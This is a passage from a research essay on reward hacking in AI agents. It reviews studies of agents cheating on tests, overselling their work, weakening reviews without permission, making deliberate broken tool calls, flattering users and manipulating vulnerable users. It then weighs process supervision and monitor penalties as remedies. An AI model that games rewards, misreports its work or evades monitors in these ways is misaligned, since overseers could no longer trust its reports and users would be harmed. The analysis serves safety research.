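Vaid's results also suggest how a rare habit could become common without further training. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats then cheated themselves. Among agents exposed to an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. But the habit did not carry over well beyond the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents, planting one persistent cheater and labelling no work as accepted. Cheating spread to 30% of agents on the first problem, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed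 the rule.

A test that no honest solution can pass puts more pressure on an agent than most real work does, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments. These results therefore don't show how often agents take such shortcuts in real use.

### What people found in real use

For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce examined about 8,600 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest came from Transluce's own staff. The group looked for "overselling", in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens a test or a review process without permission. It counted a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

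| Sessions | Behaviour | All cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce staff | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce staff | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Transluce found these cases by having a language model read each session's trajectory and judge it against a written rubric. A second model challenged every verdict of "severe", and people checked samples and revised the rubric. Counting finished tasks would not have separated these sessions from honest ones, and might have made some of them look better, since an agent that merges its own code without review finishes more work.

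The rates of severe cases could be too high or too low. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agents could break. Many other sessions had no review process to evade. Transluce also found that omissions, such as leaving out a required review, were harder to detect than active misconduct. A refund agent that skips an identity check makes this kind of omission.

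None of this shows where the behaviour came from. Agents often described switching off a check as "pragmatic", and Transluce attributes many severe cases to overeagerness. Training on final results could teach an agent to treat checks as obstacles, but so could imitating hurried programmers. Transluce had no versions of the same models without that training to compare them with.

OpenAI has traced at least two habits of released models back to a reward. In the first case, several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins, which was harmless and visible to anyone reading the replies. According to Rogero's account of OpenAI's explanation, a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had given higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on replies from the trained ones, which passed the habit on to models that the original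 reward had not shaped directly.

In the second habit, which was easier to miss, GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A bug in training had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. OpenAI's staff named the habit "Calculator Hacking", and it made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release. OpenAI described it in a post on testing models with real user traffic, which Longterm Wiki dates to December 2025 and Jayjader, a user of the forum platform Lemmy, quotes.

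A usage metric would probably have missed this, because users who wanted a sum still got one. OpenAI found the habit with an evaluation built from real conversations with GPT-5. It describes a similar check for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI took anonymised conversations representative of an earlier model's traffic, had the new model regenerate the last reply, and labelled the new replies automatically. Such a check measures what the model did in its reply, not whether the user came back or closed the conversation.

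Calculator Hacking is the clearest of these cases as evidence for the fourth premise, because OpenAI identified both the faulty reward and the habit in use. However, it is not evidence against outcome rewards, because the bug rewarded a step in the work, using the web tool, and GPT-5.1 learned to perform that step superficially.

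## When signals from use become the training reward

In the cases so far, a company trained an agent first and measured it in use afterwards. Some companies now feed those measurements back into training, so that users' behaviour becomes the reward. The fourth premise then needs no separate evidence, because the agent learns its habits from the same users it goes on to serve. Training also optimises the metric much harder than an A/B test does, because it adjusts the whole model to raise the score instead of choosing between two versions.

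Suppose the shop rewarded its refund agent for every ticket that real customers left closed. In the earlier model, skipped identity checks became common after about 11 rounds. At one round every five hours, that would take a little over two days. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours, though a real update changes a model much less than one of those rounds does.

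### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor first tried the method on Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion that one keystroke accepts. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, a suggestion earns on average

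$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so it pays to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) with fewer interruptions.

Composer carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain why Cursor wanted to train it on live use as well as in simulation: it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. One cycle goes like this:

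1. Cursor serves the current version to users, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training system works out how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests. One is CursorBench, which, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), consists of tasks from the real coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
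5. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version.

The speed matters because training works best on data from the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch.

Jackson and colleagues don't publish the full reward, but they say part of it comes from the edits Composer makes. The measures in their A/B tests give an idea of the rest. With Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Without baselines or margins of error, it is hard to tell how much of this a user would notice. The first two measures reflect the responses of people who have to keep working with the code, which a simulated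 test lacks. None of the three depends on how Composer arrived at an edit, except through the time it took.

### Two shortcuts that Composer learned

Composer needs tools to read files and run commands, and it sometimes calls them incorrectly. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a negative reward.

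A simple version of the reward shows how this could happen. Suppose training gives a reward of +1 for a good result and −1 for a bad one. On a task where Composer fails 80% of the time, an honest attempt averages −0.6, so training makes honest attempts less likely. Cursor threw away examples with broken calls, so no update directly makes those calls less likely, and they gain some of the probability that honest attempts lose. On easy tasks, honest attempts average a positive reward, so training makes them more likely and broken calls less likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the simple version, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for an honest attempt.

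The second shortcut was subtler. A bad edit could lower Composer's reward, but code it didn't write could not, so it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, which is often what a user wants. Doing nothing also earns 0 in Tab's reward, but a suggestion likely to be accepted earns more, so Tab still makes suggestions when it should. Because of a quirk in Composer's reward, the incentive to hold back never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues write that without a correction the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. They caught the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. They don't say how they noticed the broken calls.

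Users could see both habits. A broken call leaves the task undone, and a needless question makes the user write a reply. Many users were probably annoyed, but the reward penalised Composer too little for this, or not at all. The fault was in how Cursor converted users' behaviour into a reward, and Cursor's staff found the second shortcut only by watching a measure that was not part of that reward.

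### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward is a possible weak point, but they argue that it also makes shortcuts harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users who are trying to get something done are "less forgiving", and each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report. If the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher is by definition better.

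That last claim is true, but in both shortcuts the reward did not capture what users wanted. The contrast with simulation is also too sharp, because developers who looked beyond the score could find the problem in both settings. While training Composer 2 in simulated environments, Cursor's researchers watched for odd behaviour and found the model leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments and doing everything through the command line. They added rewards to correct such habits.

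Still, there is good evidence that users notice a lot. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team calls users the most faithful verifiers, and fairly robust ones, because they judge by actual usefulness. The team had a language model label 535,737 rounds of conversation between a coding assistant and the company's senior engineers. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' replies were negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral. More than three quarters of the complaints were about faulty execution or misunderstood requests. Training on these labels produced a score of 28.1% on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

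Those complaints are mostly about results. The Qwen team also removed the assistant's reasoning and lengthy tool output before labelling, so a label could reflect a hidden step only if the engineer had noticed it and objected. A shortcut that drew no comment would usually fall in a round labelled neutral. Training pushes the model away from negative rounds but has it imitate neutral ones, so the model would learn to repeat the shortcut.

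Meta came closer to directly testing whether users penalize a hack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji (a "Love reaction"). They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction relative to rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

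| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions in the A/B test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The most heavily trained version, which had the best result on the metric, sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading replies, and they treat this kind of hack as a hard limit on how strongly they can optimize for the signal. The test shows that users' displeasure was too weak to show up in a signal that only about one message in a thousand receives, but not that users liked the goodbyes, since the extra hearts may have come mostly from a warmer tone.

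Meta's chatbot learns from its users through a reward model, and it could exploit errors in that model even without misleading users. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system, argues for training directly on live signals because they reflect real preferences and so reduce reward hacking. In its A/B test, direct signals raised watch time by 0.610%, against 0.537% with a reward model. A recommender that had learned to keep people watching against their better judgement would also raise watch time, so this result can't show whether there was less hacking.

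Averages can also hide a shortcut that works on only a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them, and behaved properly with everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, but the finding weakens the idea that a large number of sensible users protects the rest.

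Cursor's reply therefore holds for shortcuts, such as an edit that breaks the program, that a user soon notices, dislikes, and reacts to in a way that affects the reward. The reply is weaker for a false pass that is discovered later, because Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a bug that appears the following week will probably be too late to count. The reply fails when a forbidden method produces a good result. A programmer whose agent downloaded the published fix, as the Qwen agents did, would keep the edit, and the reward would go up.

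As agents work for longer, Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. The signal may then be more like an outcome reward, and users may see less of the method. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes feedback on individual steps, but this comes from Cursor during training, not from users.

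### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

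Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, among other things, and the training reward used these ratings too. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly mentioned flattery, and OpenAI had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

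The release went to all users by Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring usage, user feedback and internal signals, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday. This partly supports Cursor's case, since wider use exposed in a weekend a problem that the A/B test had missed.

But flattery is visible in the output. Anyone who reads a flattering reply can notice it, compare it with last week's replies and complain, which is how testers could sense a problem before the release. A skipped identity check leaves nothing odd in the reply, so a tester chatting with the refund agent would only find it pleasantly quick. The episode shows that a shared signal can mislead a developer about a visible fault. It gives no reason to expect that a fault in the agent's method would be discovered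 within two days.

### User behaviour as a guide to the reward

Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor, used its testers' behaviour to decide what to reward, without letting it score individual runs. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, describe a model that looks for bugs in a programmer's latest changes. In training, the reward depends on how the model's list compares with a known list of real bugs. Precision $P$ is the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall $R$ is the share of real bugs that the model reports. The developers wanted to raise a combined score over all tasks,

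$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ puts more emphasis on precision. They began with $\beta = 1$, but colleagues who tried the model in their own work found that it flagged many harmless changes, so they switched to 0.5.

Training needs a reward for each run, and averaging $F_\beta$ over runs gives a different number. Suppose one run has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another has the reverse. Their $F_{0.5}$ scores average 0.40, but the score computed from average precision and average recall is 0.60. Feng and colleagues therefore replaced the curve with a straight-line approximation near the model's starting point, which does average correctly, and arrived at

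$$\text{reward} = \tfrac12 P + R.$$

Recall counts double even though the change was meant to favour precision, because the model was missing so many bugs that finding more of them was the quickest way to raise the overall score. At $\beta = 0.5$, the slope for precision divided by the slope for recall is $4R^2/P^2$, so a ratio of ½ implies that recall started at roughly 35% of precision.

Cognition also recorded how long its testers waited before switching away from the tool, and in a second training phase it subtracted a penalty based on the share who would already have left. When the reward included this penalty from the start, the model tended to become very fast and shallow and missed real bugs, a problem that training for skill first avoided.

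Under this design a run can't raise its reward by pleasing or wearing down a user, because no user grades it. It can still exploit the language model that checks its list, or gaps in the list of known bugs. But testers' complaints remain a separate source of information, and Cognition also kept a set of bugs from its own code out of training. The trained model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on held-out tasks of the same kind as the training data, but on Cognition's own bugs it was 0.29 behind on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the separate set, the developers would have judged the model much more favorably.

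### What to keep out of the reward

If closed tickets are the reward, a rise in closed tickets is no longer independent evidence that the agent is doing its job. A shop that trains on signals from use therefore has to keep some of them out of the reward. The choice of signals matters because two similar checks are little better than one. User ratings would not work, since customers like skipping identity checks. The shop should keep out the log of calls to the identity tool, the fraud losses that appear months later, and the judgement of someone who reads a sample of trajectories. It should also keep out close substitutes for these, such as a model trained to predict the reader's judgement.

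The held-back signal must also be able to block a release. OpenAI had such a signal in its expert testers' judgments but gave the A/B test more weight. It later committed to blocking releases over qualitative signs of trouble, even when A/B tests look good.

Developers will be tempted to train on these signals, because anything that exposes a shortcut is an obvious addition to the reward. Cursor saw Composer's edit rate falling and changed the reward to steady it. To the extent that the new reward responds to the edit rate itself, a steady rate no longer shows that Composer edits when it should. Cursor would need a different check, such as having someone read a sample of Composer's clarifying questions and judge whether the users' requests were unclear.

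## Rewarding the steps of the work

If agents learn bad methods because training rewards only the outcome, the obvious remedy is to reward the method too. The shop could include the identity tool's log in the training reward, so that the refund agent is also rewarded for verifying customers. The log would no longer be independent evidence, but the first premise would be false for this step because training would check it. An agent that has learned to verify every customer has not learned the shortcut of skipping verification, so it matters less that the resolution rate cannot detect that shortcut.

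Process supervision takes several forms:

- A step label is a person's verdict on one step of a trajectory. A member of staff might mark a payment as wrong because the agent made it before checking the customer's identity.
- A learned step scorer, usually called a process reward model, is a model that developers train on such labels so that it can score new steps.
- A rule-based step check is a program that tests one condition, for example that a confirmed code comes before the payment.
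- A milestone is an intermediate point that a run should reach, such as "customer verified", and that earns a reward of its own.
- With approval by an overseer, a person or a model rates each action by how sensible it looks, without waiting to see how the run ends.

### How big the bonus has to be

Suppose the refund agent gets a reward of 1 for a successful ticket, as before, plus a bonus $w$ for calling the identity tool. An agent that verifies customers then averages $0.6 + w$, and one that skips the check averages 0.9. Verifying has the higher average reward once $w$ is above 0.3.

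However, the agent can also call the tool, which emails a code, and pay the refund without waiting for the customer to type the code back. This method loses no customers and still earns the bonus, so its average reward is $0.9 + w$. Raising the bonus does not help, because the agent earns it with either method.

Under a stricter rule, the agent earns the bonus only if the tool confirmed the code before the payment. In the made-up shop, 30% of customers give up when the agent asks for a code, so the honest agent would earn the bonus on 70% of tickets.

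| Method | Average reward, bonus for calling the tool | Average reward, bonus for a confirmed code |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies and waits | $0.6 + w$ | $0.6 + 0.7w$ |
| Skips the check | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sends a code and pays at once | $0.9 + w$ | 0.9 |

Now $w$ has to be above $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43, for the honest method to beat both of the others. The designer had to think of the hollow check and estimate how many customers give up.

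Process supervision works very well for a rule this simple, because a program can apply the rule to every run without anyone labeling data. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes such checks from learned step scorers, which it says bring back the "gameability and opacity" that verifiable rewards had removed for final results. Its method checks each step against a contract derived from the declared inputs and outputs of the program part that runs it. Many steps can't be checked this way, because it takes judgement to decide whether a search was worth making or an explanation was fair to the customer. Most research on process supervision has been about supplying that judgement.

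### Early results in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of the two types of feedback. It reports two error rates for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on school arithmetic problems. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error, the mathematical counterpart of a corrupt success, is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step, according to human annotators.

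| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the final answer only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then a step scorer picks the best of 96 answers | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the step scorer, which also picks the answer | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| The same, with a scorer trained only on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

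The models in the first two rows do almost equally well on final answers, although the outcome-trained model needed only one to four tokens of human input per problem and imitation needed hundreds. Their reasoning differs much more. In one example, the outcome-trained model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the right total. The trace error rates are noisy. The outcome-trained model's 19.8% would be 7.9% if mistakes counted only when both annotators marked them, and 31.7% if one annotator was enough. The range for imitation is 4.8% to 18.0%.

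The last row is surprising because a scorer trained only on whether final answers were right produced reasoning as sound as the scorer trained on step labels. Its verdicts on single steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They caution that this result may be special to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other domains a bad method can help, and they give the example of an assistant that manipulates users into reporting more satisfaction. The same is true of the refund agent, which scores higher when it skips the check.

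They generally advise using outcome feedback where there is a reliable and complete measure, and process feedback elsewhere. The shop's count of closed tickets is fairly reliable but not complete.

In the same year Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation, made the broader case in an essay, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They wanted systems that split a task into parts people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning. They argued that in the short run this extends machine learning to tasks where nobody has outcomes to train on, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, and that in the long run it avoids systems that game their outcome measures.

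OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) then tested step labels on harder problems and at a much larger scale. People marked the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and produced about 800,000 labels. The researchers trained a step scorer on these labels and rated each solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. They then had a fixed model write 1,860 solutions to each problem and used the scorer to choose one. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

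The two scorers had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical data, and the step scorer again did better. They chose not to train the model that wrote the solutions on either scorer's ratings, so their result shows that a step scorer is good at choosing among solutions from a model that was not trained on its ratings. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of the scorer, because the model learns to write whatever scores well.

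### Approval without hindsight

Another line of work keeps the foresight of an overseer and drops the foresight of the training algorithm. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action on two terms only:

$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward for step $t$, and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also credit the step with later rewards, even if nobody understood why the step led to them. An agent trained with MONA gains nothing from a long plan that the overseer does not recognise as useful. The experiments covered two-step tasks for language models and longer tasks in a simulated grid, where the danger was that the agent would tamper with a sensor.

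In the refund example, some customers leave a few turns after the agent asks for a code. Ordinary training counts those losses against the request, while MONA leaves them out and relies on the overseer's rating instead. This removes one incentive to skip the check, but another remains. Paying the refund at once closes the ticket in the same step, for an average immediate reward of 0.9, so the overseer would have to rate asking for the code more than 0.9 higher than paying at once for training to favor the check. Skipping the check is a single-step shortcut. MONA is designed to prevent shortcuts that take several steps, and it leaves single-step ones to the overseer, who can judge them more easily.

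Uesato and colleagues had made a related argument about user satisfaction. If an assistant's reward is a rating at the end, it can get a higher reward by steering users early on towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, the assistant gets no reward for the later effect of that early steering.

### Why outcome rewards prevailed

The training method that spread from 2025 on was nevertheless outcome-based. DeepSeek, its best-known developer, tried scoring steps early in its work on R1 but gave this up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) sets out the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A model that scores steps also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in DeepSeek's words, and needs a retraining pipeline.

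DeepSeek did give some feedback on the reasoning. R1-Zero, the version trained without human examples, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the team began with several thousand readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. That reward lowered performance slightly, which the team accepted because people prefer readable text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that a later stage of R1's training, after the model had developed its reasoning skills, used learned reward models for people's preferences.

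There is now direct evidence that models can game step scorers. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to maximise the product of its step scores, which Lightman and colleagues had used to choose among finished solutions. It solved 31.2% of school arithmetic problems, while the same model trained on final answers solved 71.1%. On hard problems, its average score was 0.51 from the scorer used in training and 0.03 from a second step scorer that was not, which suggests that it had learned to produce whatever the first scorer rated highly.

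For a 7-billion-parameter model, the damage almost disappeared, with scores of 61.0% against 61.7% on a standard set of competition problems. So DeepSeek's "inevitably" is too strong, but a developer who relies on a learned step scorer still needs a way to detect when its scores stop tracking good work.

### Step scores that defer to the outcome

VeriGate uses step scores only for problems where every attempt fails. Outcome rewards teach the model nothing in these cases, because if all 16 attempts fail, each reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. When training began, this was true of 45.6% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's training problems, and of 82.9% on a harder set. Each step gets credit for its own score and the scores of the steps after it, relative to the average for that problem, so a trick that raises the scores of all attempts equally earns no credit.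 When at least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails, the verifier alone determines the reward.

Agrawal and colleagues report that this improved average accuracy by about 12% for the larger model. Most of that gain comes from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, equivalent to going from two to three correct answers out of 30. Without that benchmark, the average relative gain is about 4%.

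Such a gate would have almost no effect on the refund agent. Even if the agent verified every customer, all 16 attempts would fail only about once in two million groups ($0.4^{16}$). In nearly every other group, training would depend on the verifier's scores alone, and those scores favour skipping the check.

Milestones raise a similar difficulty. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo et al., 2026) describes training agents to operate a phone through its screen, using milestones derived from the agents' own successes. A language model reads a run that passed the outcome check and extracts key points, such as "Search button clicked". The agent earns a reward when the description of an action closely matches the next milestone in order. A successful run earns this reward only at milestones, and a failed run earns partial credit for the share of milestones it reached. When an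 agent finds a better route, the language model rewrites the milestones to match. The weight on milestones shrinks during training, so the outcome reward gradually counts for more.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter agent | Success on AndroidWorld | Success on MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome reward | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Process reward | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Milestones | 44.0% | 61.1% |

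On the hardest AndroidWorld tasks, training with the outcome reward lowered an agent's success rate from 14.3% to 9.5%, while training with milestones raised it to 19.0%. These figures look like three, two and four tasks out of 21, too few to show much by themselves, but milestones also scored higher than the outcome reward overall on both benchmarks.

Partial credit would help the honest refund agent, because it would earn some reward even when the customer gave up at the identity check. But the milestones come from runs that passed the outcome check. If one of those runs skipped the identity check, the list might never include that step. Even if it did, the language model might drop the step as a detour after seeing a run that closed the ticket without it. Matching on the description of an action could also give credit to the hollow check.

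These designs treat a good step as one that leads to a passing result. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state this requirement exactly. Let $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the set of actions that are best for the final outcome after a history $h$, and $\mathcal{A}^*_{S}(h)$ the set that is best for the total of the step rewards. Every way of maximising the step rewards also maximises the outcome if and only if

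$$\mathcal{A}^*_{S}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^*_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{for every } h.$$

Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a puzzle in which an agent has to guess a hidden target and can first take a penalty to consult tools. Small models trained on the outcome learned to plan nearly as well as an exact calculation. Models rewarded for the immediate progress of each step behaved as though only the next step mattered. As the researchers gave each action more credit for later progress, behaviour moved towards the best plan. Once the weight on later progress reached a value between 0.90 and 0.95, the step rewards stopped breaking the condition on the test cases. This result helps explain why MONA, whose training algorithm looks only one step ahead, needs a far-sighted overseer. The tasks were small and the scoring rules were written by hand, so the experiment did not test learned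 scorers.

Potential-based shaping is one known way to meet the condition. It rewards reaching a good intermediate state and subtracts that reward later, so the total ranks the methods as before. The refund agent would receive $w$ when it verifies the customer and lose that $w$ when the run ends. The honest agent would again average 0.6, and the one that skips the check 0.9.

The condition is the right one when the outcome reward captures everything the developer cares about and the step rewards only speed up learning. The bonus for a confirmed code works because it breaks the condition by giving more total reward to a method that closes fewer tickets. A step reward that does not change which method gets the most reward does not help against a forbidden method.

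### Learning to judge steps from results

Step labels are expensive, and DeepMind's finding that a scorer can learn to judge steps from final answers suggested a way to avoid them. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models as judges. The judge reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step as valid or not, and then predicts whether the result is correct. Its reward depends only on that prediction. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter judge from 60.3 to 85.2 on a benchmark of finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions. Without special training, GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 as a judge.

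The gains were much smaller on agent tasks. The same model's accuracy at finding the first wrong step rose from 43.7% to 49.1%, and the other two models tested ended at 45.0% and 46.0%. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent may fail because it left out an action, gathered too little evidence or explored without result, and none of these necessarily shows up as a clearly wrong step.

They also derive a lower bound on what such a judge must learn about the steps:

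$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information that the judge's reasoning $Z$ carries about the true step labels $Y$, given what the judge knew before reasoning, $R$. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the judge's initial uncertainty about the outcome $D$, and $H_b(P_e)$ rises from zero as the judge's error rate $P_e$ goes from zero to one half. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known. For math problems it is small, because correct steps nearly always give a correct answer.

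Suppose half the refund agent's runs verify the customer and half don't, the only step label records whether the check took place, and the judge has no other clues. The uncertainty about the outcome is then 0.81 bits without the label and 0.72 bits with it. Even a judge that was always right about the outcome would be guaranteed to carry only 0.09 bits of information about the check, out of a possible 1 bit. It might also learn to favor runs that skip the check, since those succeed more often.

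The judges could also take shortcuts. One weaker model kept getting better at predicting outcomes, while the accuracy of its step labels peaked early and then fell. It had apparently learned to recognize wrong solutions without locating the errors.

### Correction at the point of the mistake

Cursor took a more direct approach with Composer 2.5, giving the model text feedback alongside rewards during reinforcement learning, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. When the model made a wrong tool call, for instance, Cursor inserted text that suggested better tools and used the corrected output to teach the model. This feedback targets the step where the error occurred, whereas a reward at the end spreads credit or blame over the whole run. Cursor also rewarded brief and elegant output.

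A shop could do the same whenever its refund agent tried to pay an unverified customer. It would insert a text such as "verify the customer first" before the payment, and training would push the agent towards what it did after reading that text. This requires a way to detect the mistake. A wrong tool call often produces an error message, but a skipped check does not, so someone has to write a rule that the check must come before the payment.

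### Methods that nobody listed

A single rule covers the identity check without the rigidity that Anthropic warned about, because the check is one required step at a known point. Rules against forbidden routes are harder to write because an agent can find new routes. The Qwen team had removed the obvious ways to look up a published fix, but its agents reconnected to GitHub instead. A step reward would have caught that only if someone had anticipated it, or if a scorer could recognise an unfamiliar route as illegitimate.

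For some work, nobody knows which steps are good. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout. Developers can train an agent on the chip's power use and area, but feedback on the steps would require detailed expert knowledge of layout design. The researchers conclude that process-based training can compete in general only if people come to understand more of the work, perhaps with help from AI systems. Training on an overseer's approval has the same limit, because the agent gets no credit for a good move that the overseer doesn't recognize as good.

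### What the shop sees afterwards

Suppose the training works and the refund agent verifies every customer. The step reward made the training signal less like the metric, which is an improvement by the reasoning about overlapping checks, but the metric stayed the same. In an A/B test on resolution rate, this agent would score 30 points lower than one that skips the check, even though its training worked.

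The pressure to skip the check also returns if the shop later trains the agent on closed tickets from real use without the bonus.

The bonus may also teach the agent to do the check only when it believes the check is rewarded. The late o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied tended to keep or break a promise depending on what they believed the grader rewarded. An agent like that might skip the check in a shop whose instructions mention only resolved tickets.

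The shop could address all of this by counting only refunds with a confirmed code. But its metric would then depend on the same log as the training reward. An agent that had learned to get a confirmation without the customer, for example by reading the code in the shop's outgoing mail, would score well on both the metric and the reward.

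## Penalising shortcuts that are detected

A monitor that reads the whole trajectory could flag the refund agent for taking a code from the shop's outgoing mail, and the training system could then subtract a penalty from that run's reward. The developer needs less foresight to use a penalty than a step reward, because a language model serving as the monitor may recognise a bad method that nobody listed. How well the penalty works depends on how accurately the monitor detects shortcuts.

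### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the monitor flags half of the runs in which the refund agent openly skips the identity check, and 2% of honest runs. Each flag lowers the reward by $L$, so the average reward is $0.6 - 0.02L$ for honest work and $0.9 - 0.5L$ for the open shortcut. Honest work has the higher average reward when $0.48L > 0.3$, or $L > 0.625$.

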